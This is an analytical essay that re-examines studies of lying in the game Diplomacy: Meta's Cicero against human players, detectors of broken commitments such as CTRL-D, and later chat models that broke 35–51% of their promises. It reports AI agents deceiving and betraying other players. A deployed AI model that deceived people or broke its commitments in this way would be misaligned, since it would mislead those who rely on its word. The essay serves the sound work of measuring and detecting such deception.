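Only the humans could label the messages they sent and received. Before each round of negotiation, humans entered the moves they were planning, and the software logged Cicero's plans. Wongkamjan and colleagues used these records to measure persuasion, but not to work out which broken promises had been lies.

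Cicero was stronger than the human players and won 20 of the 24 games. As Austria, humans finished with an average of one supply centre, while Cicero averaged 7.9. Humans did best as France, where they averaged 6.7 centres to Cicero's 7.7.

Cicero doesn't seem to owe this success to its negotiating. In a separate experiment, the researchers had it play 180 games against copies of itself, in which only three of the seven copies could send messages. Copies that could send meaningful messages did barely better than copies that sent random ones from old games. The best form of communication added about 0.2 centres, which could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. A player who wins by tactics has less need to lie than one who is losing and must talk others into helping.

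### How the detector works

To check a promise against a player's orders, a program first has to work out which move the player promised. Wongkamjan and colleagues did this with abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation that breaks a sentence down into concepts and the roles that people and things play in them. In an example from their later paper, *Should I Trust You?*, Austria fears an attack on Serbia and asks Italy to "please support hold". In simplified form, the AMR looks like this:

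```
propose
   who:  Austria
   what: support
      who:  Italy
      what: hold
         unit:  Austrian
         where: Serbia
```

Everything except the proposal, the support and the hold comes from context. The message doesn't name Italy, and only an earlier part of the sentence mentions Serbia.

This makes the translation hard to automate. The researchers started with a general-purpose English parser, a program that turns sentences into AMR, and trained it on the messages from human games that their annotators had marked up. They scored it by how closely its output matched the annotators' versions, with 100 as a perfect match. The parser scored 22.8 before this training and 61.9 after it. Giving the parser each message's sender and recipient, replacing pronouns with country names and spelling out abbreviated provinces raised the score to 66.6, so even the final version got a good deal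 wrong.

Once the program has a promised move, the test itself is simple:

BC(*a*, *A*) = 1 if *a* ∉ *A*, and 0 otherwise

As before, *a* is the promised move and *A* is the set of orders the player finally submitted, while ∉ means "is not in". A result of 1 means the player broke a commitment. Suppose England offers to support a German fleet from the Skagerrak into Sweden, and Germany agrees. Agreeing counts as promising, so *a* is the order for that fleet to move to Sweden. If Germany sends the fleet to attack England in Norway instead, *A* doesn't contain *a*, so Germany has broken its commitment.

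The detector uses only messages and orders, so it works the same way for humans and for Cicero. But it misses agreements that players reach over a long exchange, because it considers only one earlier message. In one long conversation, France and Germany agree to keep their border clear of units. Germany then moves into the Ruhr, on that border, and the detector doesn't flag the move. The detector also raises many false alarms. Experts who checked a sample of its flags agreed with only about half of them.

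### Three measures with different results

The study has three measures of dishonesty, but only the detector covers every combination of sender and recipient.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Recipient suspected a lie | Sender labelled a lie | Detector found a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 6,960 | 1,005 (14.4%) | No labels | 53 (0.76%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | No labels | No labels | 77 (0.58%) |
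| Humans to Cicero | 5,151 | No labels | 273 | 63 (1.2%) |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 162 (7.1%) | 45 | 35 (1.5%) |

The messages in the table add up to 41 more than the study's stated total of 27,665, a difference too small to affect any of the rates.

Humans distrusted Cicero more than they distrusted each other. They suspected its messages of being lies twice as often, and in a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, but only 17% agreed that the AI players did (calculated). However, suspicion was a very poor guide to lying. Of the 162 messages between humans that the recipient suspected, the sender had labelled only five as lies. Nobody can run the same check on the 1,005 suspicions about Cicero, so its 14.4% suspicion rate shows only how much people distrusted it.

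The self-labels cover only the humans, who admitted to 318 lies.

According to the detector, Cicero broke commitments in a smaller share of its messages than humans did, the opposite of what suspicion suggests. Humans broke commitments in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. This is the main evidence for Wongkamjan and colleagues' conclusion that "humans are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero".

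To measure persuasion, the researchers looked for cases where one player suggested a move and the other then ordered it, even though the second player's plan from before the negotiation didn't include it. Humans and Cicero both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with other humans and 8.6% with Cicero. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts with humans and 7.0% with copies of itself.

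Lee's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, an article for the University of Southern California institute where some of the researchers work, describes humans as "more intentionally deceptive" than Cicero. The study can't support that wording, because the detector ignores intention and there are no self-labels from Cicero to compare with the human ones. Lee also writes that humans lied more to Cicero once they recognized it as an AI. That is plausible, but the published counts show only who received the lies, not whether people told them before or after working out which players were Cicero.

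### Did humans lie more to Cicero than to each other?

Humans told 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all 7,395 messages that humans sent, whoever received them. These percentages don't show that people lied to Cicero six times as readily, because most of the messages went to Cicero, which held most of the seats. Even if people had been equally honest with everyone, most of their lies would have gone to Cicero.

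For each kind of recipient, the chance that a message was a lie is the number of lies divided by the number of messages sent.

| Recipient | Self-labelled lies | Share of all human messages | Share of messages to that recipient (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 273 | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Other humans | 45 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

After the correction, people lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often as they lied to each other, rather than six times. These rates also look more like those from other games. In Peskov and colleagues' games, where everyone was human and there was a prize for lying, the lying rate was about 5%. In the games with Cicero, it was 2% between humans and a little over 5% towards Cicero.

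Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero strategically because they believed it doesn't hold grudges. Cicero was also usually winning, and players in a weak position may lie most to whoever threatens them. And some people may feel less guilty about lying to a program. The study wasn't designed to tell these explanations apart.

The detector doesn't show the same pattern, even for the same people in the same games. It found slightly more broken commitments in messages between humans (1.5%) than in messages from humans to Cicero (1.2%). That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people broke their promises to Cicero 2.7 times as often. Perhaps many of their lies to Cicero were about alliances or other players, which the detector can't check.

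### Broken commitments per message and per player

Cicero's 99 seats produced 130 broken commitments and the 69 human seats produced 98. How the two compare depends on what you divide by.

| | Cicero | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Broken commitments | 130 | 98 |
| Messages per seat | 205 | 107 |
| Broken commitments per 100 messages | 0.64 | 1.3 |
| Broken commitments per seat | 1.31 | 1.42 |

The figures in this table are calculated from the published counts. Humans broke commitments about twice as often as Cicero per message, but at a similar rate per seat. If humans had matched Cicero's rate per seat, the detector would have found 91 broken commitments by humans instead of 98, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

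The results differ because Cicero sent so many messages, and small talk lowers any rate per message. It averaged 205 messages a game, compared with 132 in Meta's league, where turns were half as long (both averages are calculated). About two-thirds of its messages went to other copies of Cicero.

Looking only at conversations between a human and Cicero reduces this problem, since each has one player of each kind. Humans again broke more commitments in those conversations, 63 to Cicero's 53, but the difference could be chance.

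Humans broke commitments to other humans twice as often per message as Cicero did, but the difference per opponent was modest. On average, a human received about one broken commitment from every five Ciceros they played with, and about one from every four fellow humans (calculated). Wongkamjan and colleagues don't list how many humans were in each game, but there were two to four per game and 69 in total, so the possible range for these averages is narrow.

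Counting per seat is also biased, probably in the humans' favor. Losing players have fewer units and so fewer moves to promise, and a player with no units has none. Humans who played Austria or Turkey finished with about one centre on average, so many of them must have been out of the game or close to it. Cicero usually had more units and therefore more chances to break its word. Wongkamjan and colleagues say the detector missed some broken commitments partly because human conversations are long, so it may have missed more of them by humans than by Cicero.

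On the other hand, haste may explain some of the human total, since a player who forgot a promise in the rush would count as having broken it. The average human sent and received about 240 messages in a game (calculated). If the game ran for 14 turns of ten minutes, that is one message every 35 seconds, and the player also had to label each one, plan moves and enter orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that the volume of messages early in the game might overwhelm inexperienced players, and suggest turns of 15 minutes. Haste doesn't affect Cicero in this way, though its plan can change at any moment.

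### The missing number of promises

To know how far to trust each side's promises, you need to divide the number it broke by the number it made, not by messages or seats. A player who breaks one of two promises is less reliable than a player who breaks two of 20, even though the second player has broken more.

Wongkamjan and colleagues calculate this kind of rate for persuasion, dividing successes by attempts, but not for commitments. They also don't report how many commitments the detector found, which could change the result. Suppose that one in ten of Cicero's messages and one in five of the humans' messages contained a commitment (invented proportions). Cicero would have broken 6.4% of its commitments and humans 6.6%, which is practically the same. If the proportion were one in ten for both, humans would have broken 13%, about twice Cicero's rate.

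There is some evidence both ways on whether humans broke a larger share of their promises than Cicero did. Humans and Cicero suggested moves to other players in about the same share of their messages. If they also promised moves of their own equally often, humans broke about twice as large a share of their promises. But a player can make many suggestions and few promises. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told Lee that what Cicero says over a game is "garbage" and reflects what Diplomacy players have said before rather than what Cicero is doing. If much of Cicero's talk was empty in this way, it may have made few promises that anyone could check, which would partly explain its low rate per message.

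The detector has to extract a promised move before checking the orders for it, so the researchers should be able to produce the count. Outsiders can't, because the data isn't public. Wongkamjan and colleagues' paper doesn't link to the messages and orders from the 24 games, and its page in the publisher's archive offers only the paper. For their later work on detecting lies, Wongkamjan and colleagues used messages from Peskov and colleagues' games and a collection of games from Meta instead of the 24 games.

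A rate per commitment would also let readers compare Cicero with later chat models, whose betrayal rates are calculated as a share of promises.

### Why 4.3% and 0.76% are not comparable

In this study, humans labelled 4.3% of their messages as lies, and Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to humans. A self-labelled lie and a broken commitment are different things, so these figures don't show that humans were between five and six times as dishonest as Cicero. The same problem applied to the 5% from Peskov and colleagues' games.

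The 4.3% includes lies that the detector can't flag because they don't promise a particular move. In one of the 24 games, Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to a human playing Italy. The human replied, "Of course!" and offered to work with Turkey against Austria, but was deceiving Cicero. If Cicero had sent the same message with the same plans, it would not have counted toward the 0.76%.

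Such lies are common. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested their later detector on 1,000 messages from Peskov and colleagues' games, including 80 that their senders had labelled as lies. At least 41 of those 80 contained no proposal that the program could have translated into moves.

The 0.76% may include many promises that matched Cicero's plan when it made them, which a human would have labelled as true.

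Humans labeled 4.3% of their own messages as lies, but the detector found broken commitments in only 1.3% of the same people's messages. More than half of the apparent gap between humans and Cicero therefore comes from using different measures. When the detector was applied to both, humans broke commitments to other humans in 1.5% of their messages, and Cicero broke commitments to humans in 0.76%. The human rate was thus at most twice Cicero's, before allowing for how much Cicero writes.

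The same mistake can also make Cicero look worse. Humans suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies and admitted to lying in 4.3% of their own. Comparing those two figures would make Cicero seem more than three times as dishonest as the humans.

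## Why do speakers, listeners, experts and detectors label the same messages differently?

Wongkamjan and colleagues also asked experienced Diplomacy players which messages were lies, and compared their answers with the senders' labels, the recipients' suspicions and the detector's flags. The experts agreed fairly well with the detector, but hardly at all with the messages' senders or recipients. The labels differ partly because some are wrong and partly because they measure different things.

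The experts labeled messages from four of the 24 games. They probably read those games in full, because the largest comparison covers 4,792 messages, about as many as four average games contain.

### Senders and experts

Humans sent 1,611 of the messages. Senders labelled 75 of them as lies and experts labelled 16, but only three messages were on both lists.

| | Expert: lie | Expert: not a lie | Total |
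|---|---|---|---|
| Sender: lie | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Sender: not a lie | 13 | 1,523 | 1,536 |
| Total | 16 | 1,595 | 1,611 |

Even so, senders and experts gave the same answer for 94.7% of the messages. That sounds impressive, but nearly all the messages were honest in everyone's eyes. If the senders had scattered their 75 lie labels at random and the experts had done the same with their 16, they would still have agreed 94.4% of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

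kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here it is (0.9472 − 0.9444) / (1 − 0.9444), or about 0.05. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't publish kappas, so all those in this section are calculated from their published counts.

Kappa also falls when one side uses a label much more often than the other. The experts labeled 16 messages as lies, while the senders labeled 75. Even if all 16 had been among the 75, kappa would have been only 0.34. The two groups also disagreed about which messages were lies.

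Players have little reason to label an honest message as a lie, so most of the 72 messages that only the senders labelled as lies were probably real lies that the experts couldn't detect. The 13 that only the experts labelled as lies are harder to explain. The sender may have lied and not admitted it, or may have meant the message and changed plans later, in which case the sender's label was right.

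### Recipients and experts

Recipients were much more suspicious than the experts. Human players thought 289 of the 1,868 messages they received were lies, while the experts flagged 12.

| | Expert: lie | Expert: not a lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient: suspected a lie | 5 | 284 | 289 |
| Recipient: believed it | 7 | 1,572 | 1,579 |
| Total | 12 | 1,856 | 1,868 |

Kappa between the recipients' and experts' labels is about 0.02. It could not have exceeded 0.07, because recipients suspected far more messages than experts labelled as lies, so it reflects how freely recipients suspected people more than how well they chose their targets. Recipients suspected five of the 12 messages that experts labelled as lies, or 42%, compared with 15% of all messages. That hints at some skill, but 12 lies are too few to be sure.

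Recipients agreed no better with senders. Kappa is again about 0.02 for the messages between humans in all 24 games. It was 0.16, still low, in the two test games from Peskov and colleagues' study.

### The detector and experts

The detector's flags came much closer to the experts' labels.

| | Expert: lie | Expert: not a lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: broken commitment | 20 | 19 | 39 |
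| Detector: no flag | 8 | 4,745 | 4,753 |
| Total | 28 | 4,764 | 4,792 |

Three rates describe how well a detector matches whatever its designers treat as the right answer, which in this case is the experts' labels.

- *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that were lies. Here it is 20 out of 39, or 0.51.
- *Recall* is the share of lies that the detector flagged: 20 out of 28, or 0.71.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest messages that it flagged by mistake: 19 out of 4,764, or 0.4%.

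Honest messages outnumbered the experts' lies by 170 to one, so nearly half of the detector's flags were wrong even though it flagged only one honest message in 250.

Kappa is about 0.59, far higher than in the other two comparisons, but the detector still misses most of the lies that senders admit to. Across all 24 games, it flagged 98 messages from humans, while humans labelled 318 of their own messages as lies. Even if every flagged message had been an admitted lie, the detector would have caught only about 31% of those lies (calculated).

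### Lies that no order can reveal

Many lies in Diplomacy are about relationships. In one game, Austria, a human player, asked England whether Germany would work with it against France. England replied that it would be great if they teamed up. Wongkamjan and colleagues present this as a case of Austria deceiving England about an alliance. Austria knew its own intentions, but its messages didn't mention any move of its own that the detector could check against its orders.

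The experts may have identified so few of the lies that senders admitted because an offer of friendship can be insincere without any visible sign. Many sincere alliances also come to nothing, so an outsider reading the game afterwards sees much the same thing in both cases. An expert might still have done better by noticing, for instance, that Austria was friendly with England's enemies.

Wongkamjan and colleagues considered having the program track relationships and look for contradictions. They decided against it because they would first have needed data from human players about who was allied with whom during the game.

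### Promises that were honest when sent

The opposite disagreement happens when a player labels a promise as true and then breaks it. Germany asked France to keep Burgundy, a province between them, clear of units. France answered, "Yes, we can do that", labelled the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. In another game, England told Germany that it was holding London and labelled this as true, but moved its army from London to Edinburgh.

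The detector was right to flag both messages, since each player broke a commitment. But the labels may also be right if the players meant what they wrote. Wongkamjan and colleagues say that players are sometimes honest at first and then decide to break their word.

That is a plausible account of both examples, but the labels don't prove it. France could have planned to enter Burgundy all along and clicked "truth" out of habit or embarrassment. England might have forgotten what it had told Germany. It wouldn't be fair to call both flags false alarms based on the senders' labels alone, or to call both labels false denials based on the orders alone.

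### Promises that the program misread

Some disagreements are simply mistakes by the program that works out which moves a message mentions.

The program can misread conditional promises, as it did with one from Italy. Turkey had offered Italy a deal if Italy would retreat from Serbia to Budapest. Italy agreed, but only "if Serbia gets dislodged", meaning if another player forced Italy's unit out. The program took this as a promise to move *to* Serbia. Italy's unit was already there, so its orders could not include that move, and the program recorded the promise as broken.

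Short answers are also difficult because a player who writes "Sure" or "Yes, I agree" is accepting something in an earlier message, and the program has to work out what. According to Wongkamjan and colleagues, the program sometimes invented an invalid move, and the detector then reported that the player had failed to make it.

People can disagree about short answers too. Shortly before England said it was holding London, Germany announced that it would try to move to the English Channel, and England replied "Sure". That could be a promise to stay out of the Channel, a promise to help, or just a sign that England had read the message. An expert, Germany and England might each interpret it differently, and none of them would be making an error that better software could fix.

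### What the experts knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues report too little about the experts to show whether their labels should settle these disagreements. The experts know the game and have no stake in it, but we aren't told how many there were, what they read, or whether they could see the orders, the detector's flags or which players were Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues also don't report whether two experts would have labelled the same message the same way.

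The experts were supposed to be judging lies, yet they agreed much more with the detector, which ignores intention, than with the speakers, who knew their own intentions. This would make sense if the experts compared messages with orders, as the detector does and as human reviewers did in *Should I Trust You?*, a later study by the same team. If they did, the kappa of 0.59 shows that the detector can roughly imitate a person checking promises, but not that either can recognise a lie.

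| Label | What the labeller knows | What the label comes closest to measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-label | The sender's own plan when sending | Lies, and anything else the sender considers deceptive |
| Suspicion label | The conversation and the board | Distrust |
| Expert label | Not reported, but probably the orders | Broken promises that look deliberate |
| Detector's flag | The message, the one before it and the orders | Broken commitments about specific moves |

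Self-labels are the best of the four for measuring how often players set out to mislead each other, despite the incentive to hide lies. Checking promises against the orders is better for measuring how often a player can safely rely on a promise. Suspicion labels measure neither.

Another weakness of self-labels is that they depend heavily on what the speaker counts as deceptive. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), language models played Werewolf, a party game in which a few secret werewolves try to avoid exposure by the villagers. After each statement, the model that made it labelled it as deceptive or not, and leaving out relevant information counted as deception. The models labelled 69.4% of their statements as deceptive. Ordinary villagers, who have no secret role to hide, did so for 107 of 150 statements, or 71%, almost as often as the werewolves at 76% (both calculated).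 The paper gives inconsistent statement totals, so these rates are not reliable measurements, but they illustrate how a broad definition can make honest caution look the same as lying.

Researchers who train detectors also have to decide how far to trust players' labels of their own messages. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) accepts the lies that players admitted in Peskov and colleagues' study but treats all their other messages as unlabelled rather than true, which makes sense if players hid some of their lies. Its detector was trained on the assumption that 5% of messages are lies, and achieved a macro F1 of 0.60. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for lies and for truths, so a detector can do well on the many truths and still be poor at finding lies. If the score for truths was 0.95, for example, the score for lies was only 0.25. Testing also relied on the players'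 labels, so correctly detecting a hidden lie would have counted as a mistake.

### What detector errors do to the ranking

The claim that humans are more deceptive than Cicero is based on the detector's flags. Half of those flags are wrong, so the claim could be wrong too.

A detector's flags are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

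Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists have long used this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for language models that grade other models' work. The correction only works if the detector flags a larger share of lies than of truths. Because the detector's errors are measured against the experts' labels, the "true rate" here means the share of messages that the experts would have called lies.

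Suppose first that the detector makes errors at the same rate for humans and Cicero. For Cicero's messages to humans, the calculation is then:

(0.0076 − 0.0040) / (0.7143 − 0.0040) = 0.0051, or about 0.5%

| Sender and recipient | Observed rate | Corrected rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 0.76% | 0.5% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.58% | 0.3% |
| Humans to Cicero | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Humans to humans | 1.5% | 1.6% |

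Correcting for false alarms makes Cicero look better. Before the correction, the rate of detected lies between humans was twice the rate in Cicero's messages to humans. After it, the rate between humans is about three times as high. If the detector wrongly flags 0.4% of honest messages, then about 28 of the 53 flags on Cicero's messages to humans were false, compared with nine of the 35 flags on messages between humans (calculated), because Cicero sent many more messages.

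Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. For this detector, the change from overstating to understating comes at a rate of about 1.4% (calculated). Cicero's rate is well below that, and the rate between humans is slightly above it.

They also give a formula for the uncertainty, which includes uncertainty about the detector's errors. This matters because the recall of 0.71 comes from only 28 lies. The formula gives 95% intervals of 0.1 to 1.0% for Cicero's messages to humans and 0.9 to 2.7% for messages between humans (calculated). The real uncertainty is greater because the formula treats messages as independent, but one treacherous player can break several promises in a game.

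### If the errors differ between humans and Cicero

If the detector has the same error rates for humans and Cicero, correcting for those errors can change the size of the gap between their lying rates, but not which rate is higher. The ranking could be wrong only if the error rates differ, and Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report them separately for humans and Cicero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that assuming a judge has the same error rates for different models can badly mislead. In one test, a language model judged answers to biology questions from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Correcting both models with one set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval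 that excluded any lead for it. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence, but the interval was then too wide to be useful.

The Diplomacy detector is better than that judge at separating right from wrong, but it detects something much rarer, so a small difference in false positives could matter a great deal. If the false-positive rate were 0.4% for Cicero but about 1.2% for humans, the corrected rate for messages between humans would be about 0.5%, the same as Cicero's (calculated).

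The detector may raise more false alarms on human messages, because humans leave out details, add conditions and answer in one word. Cicero writes its messages from a list of planned moves, which may make them easier to translate back into moves. However, the detector may also miss more of the promises that humans break in their long conversations. If its recall were only 0.5 for humans and its false alarm rate stayed at 0.4%, the corrected rate between humans would rise to 2.3% (calculated).

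The experts' tables allow a rough check. They appear to cover the same four games, and if so, the 4,792 messages consist of 1,611 from humans and 3,181 from Cicero. A false-positive rate of 1.2% on the humans' honest messages would mean 19 false alarms, which is the detector's total for the whole sample and would leave none for Cicero. With the total fixed at 19, the gap between the corrected rates would close if about 15 of the false alarms were on human messages (calculated). Human messages made up only a third of the sample, so the detector would have had to raise false alarms at a far higher rate on them than on Cicero's. That is possible, but nothing published suggests so large a difference.

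The experts' labels give a comparison that doesn't depend on the detector. They labelled 28 messages as lies, 16 of them from humans, which leaves 12 from Cicero. That is 1.0% of the human messages and 0.4% of Cicero's (calculated). This is better evidence for the ranking than the detector's raw rates, although the counts are small and the experts may have known which player was Cicero. These are still rates per message, which favors Cicero because it sends so many messages.

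### Looking for offers that are too good to be true

All the methods so far that use the orders work only after the turn is over. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues present CTRL-D, a detector meant to warn players while they can still respond. It checks whether a proposal would make a good trick.

CTRL-D uses Cicero's value function, which estimates how well a player will do if everyone gives certain orders. In the message shown earlier in AMR form, Austria asks Italy to support its unit in Serbia against Turkey. Italy's supporting unit is in Trieste, and Austria may be planning to attack it there. CTRL-D calculates three numbers.

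| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy's prospects if it helps rather than attacking Vienna, assuming Austria keeps its word | 0.054 |
| Switch | Italy's prospects if it helps and Austria keeps its word, rather than attacking Trieste | 0.102 |
| Edge | Austria's prospects when it attacks Trieste, if Italy helps rather than attacking Vienna | 0.011 |

In symbols, let *u* be a player's estimated prospects, with the recipient's orders first and the sender's second. A hat marks the orders in the proposal, and the orders without a hat are the alternatives:

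bait = *u*(recipient): (*â*, *b̂*) − (*a*, *b̂*)

switch = *u*(recipient): (*â*, *b̂*) − (*â*, *b*)

edge = *u*(sender): (*â*, *b*) − (*a*, *b*)

All three numbers are positive in the example. The offer is attractive to Italy, Italy would suffer if Austria broke its word, and Austria would benefit from Italy's trust.

Many honest offers look like this too, since any useful alliance gives the partners a chance to hurt each other. When the researchers just set a threshold for each number, only 14% of the flagged messages were lies. They got much better results by training a small neural network on the three numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording. The training messages came from Peskov and colleagues' games, with each message labeled as a lie or not by its sender.

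In the test on 1,000 other messages from those games, 80 of which their senders had labelled as lies, CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of those were lies. This gave it a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.24. Human recipients in Peskov and colleagues' test games had a similar recall, 0.20, but a much lower precision, 0.25.

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could analyse, and the program that extracts moves made errors in the other 20. Correcting those errors by hand raised CTRL-D's recall to 0.30. Recall reached 0.41 when the researchers tested only messages that explicitly proposed moves.

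CTRL-D detects when a player could gain by breaking a promise, not whether the player plans to break it. In its one false alarm, Germany had promised Russia not to interfere with an attack on Galicia if Russia kept its Baltic fleet busy defending Sweden. CTRL-D flagged the message because Germany could have gained by breaking this promise, but Germany labelled the message as true and kept its word.

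### A language model that suspects almost everyone

Wongkamjan and colleagues gave the same task to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. They showed it the board, the conversation and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender, and asked whether the sender was being deceptive.

The model flagged 455 of the 1,000 messages as lies, and 412 of those were truthful. It caught just over half of the lies, more than twice as many as CTRL-D, but not many more than random flagging would have. Someone who flagged 455 messages at random would have caught about 36 lies, and the model caught 43 (calculated). About 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies (a precision of 0.095), compared with 8% of all the messages.

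The labels differed partly because the model relied too heavily on Cicero's predictions. A player often has several sensible moves, and choosing one that Cicero didn't predict isn't a sign of dishonesty. In one case, France truthfully described a move it was supporting. Cicero had predicted that a French army in Munich would stay where it was, and the model misread that prediction as an attack on Germany that contradicted the message.

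Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Comparing each predicted order with the message | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| The same comparison, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.094 | 0.288 |
| Supplying the bait, switch and edge values | 0.081 | 0.575 |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |

The model did no better than random guessing when given the three values that CTRL-D uses. These results are weak evidence about today's much stronger models, but they show that a language model can give a confident explanation for each verdict and still be nearly useless at detecting lies.

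The researchers then tried both methods on games from a large collection that Meta provided. These games had no self-labels, so human reviewers checked flagged messages against the conversation and the orders. The reviewers agreed with 73% of CTRL-D's flags. Its precision may have fallen from 95% because the games were different, or because the reviewers were looking for broken promises rather than lies. They didn't check the flags from the model's direct verdicts because there were too many.

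CTRL-D flagged only 1.4% of the messages in this collection, while Llama's direct verdicts flagged 41.3%. Detector errors help explain the gap. Correcting CTRL-D's figure with the error rates from the 1,000-message test gives a true rate of about 5.5% (calculated), close to the rate at which players in Peskov and colleagues' study said they lied. The agreement may be partly luck, since the false-positive rate is based on a single false alarm.

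The same correction applied to Llama's 41.3% gives a true rate well below zero (calculated), which is impossible. Llama flagged about 45% of the truthful messages in the first test, so at that rate it would have flagged more than 41.3% of the new messages even if none were lies. Its false-positive rate must therefore have been different in the new games. The correction multiplies any such change roughly tenfold, because Llama's recall was only about ten percentage points higher than its false-positive rate.

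## What do the betrayal rates of later language models mean?

The highest published rates for AI players also depend on a language model's judgments. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge whether four chat models kept their promises. By its count, the models broke between 35.2% and 51.2% of them. The human figures so far are about 1 to 5%, but they are shares of messages rather than promises. GPT-4o also used a loose definition of a promise, and some promises may have been broken through bad play.

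### How the judge counted betrayals

Each model played eight games as France against copies of Devstral Small, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders. One copy of GPT-4o sorted France's promises into four types, and a second copy checked them against France's next orders.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of promises of that type that the model broke. The figure in brackets is the share of all the model's promises that were of that type.

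| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence (not attacking, or protecting) | 18.9% (14.7%) | 34.1% (7.9%) | 28.7% (27.8%) | 49.3% (13.3%) |
| Neutrality (staying out of a conflict) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 29.9% (30.4%) |
| Offence (attacking together) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) |
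| Support (helping another player's unit) | 65.8% (18.3%) | 74.4% (17.7%) | 76.0% (35.0%) | 71.8% (8.4%) |
| All promises (calculated) | 34.2% | 44.2% | 46.2% | 51.2% |

The bottom row combines the four types. Gemini's combined rate is one percentage point below the published average of 35.2%, probably because Duffy and colleagues averaged the rates of the eight games, which gives a game with few promises as much weight as a game with many.

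Kimi's rate is the highest partly because nearly half of its promises were about joint attacks, which all four models usually failed to carry out. If every model had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, Qwen3 would have broken 45% of them, and Mistral and Kimi 48% each (calculated). Gemini's rate would still have been the lowest.

Duffy and colleagues published the final version of the study in March 2026, in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. Its betrayal figures are the same as in the 2025 preprint, but it leaves out the appendix with the judge's instructions, which are very important for interpreting those figures. It also leaves out a suggestion that future work should include human opponents.

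### A judge that agrees with itself

To test the method, Duffy and colleagues gave the same 50 messages to three copies of GPT-4o, each with a different randomness setting. The copies gave the same answer 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.5, which the researchers took as validation.

But the test shows only that GPT-4o agrees moderately well with itself. If it tends to mistake a vague suggestion for a promise, all three copies will probably make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like accuracy. Duffy and colleagues report no comparison with human labels, so we have no error rates to correct the betrayal rates, as we do for the detector used on Cicero.

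They also don't report how many promises each model made, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the models could be chance. Kimi broke a similar share of its promises in every game, but the other three varied more.

### Betrayal or bad play?

All four models broke promises to attack or give support far more often than promises to stay away. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had some understanding of the strategic drawbacks of keeping a promise, and broke promises mainly when keeping them would have tied up their units.

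Incompetence would produce much the same pattern. To keep a promise of neutrality, a model usually only has to refrain from attacking, and even a unit with no valid order does that, because it holds its position. To keep a promise of support, the model must order the right unit to support the exact move its partner is making. A model that forgot its promises and ordered every unit to hold would therefore appear to betray everyone it had promised to support, while still keeping its promises of neutrality.

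The models often ordered their units to hold. With the basic instructions, Mistral Small did so 58.9% of the time. Invalid orders probably matter less. The game engine rejected 6 to 14% of orders, while the models broke 62 to 76% of their promises about attacks and support overall (calculated). If the engine rejected promised orders at the same rate as others, rejections would account for only a small part of those broken promises.

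A valid order can still be a mistake, and the software made it especially hard to support other players. When a model chose its orders, the instructions listed the moves its units could make and the ways they could support each other. Duffy and colleagues left out the ways to support another player's units and told the model to work these out from the map. The software also warned the model that it would not see the full negotiations when writing its orders. It had to rely on its own summary, so it could easily forget a promise missing from that summary.

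The instructions also encouraged some betrayals by telling models to "expand aggressively" and avoid holding, which makes it harder to keep a promise to stay put. Duffy and colleagues later found that better instructions made Mistral's support orders succeed more often, but they don't report whether its betrayal rate fell, which would have helped show how many of the betrayals were mistakes in play.

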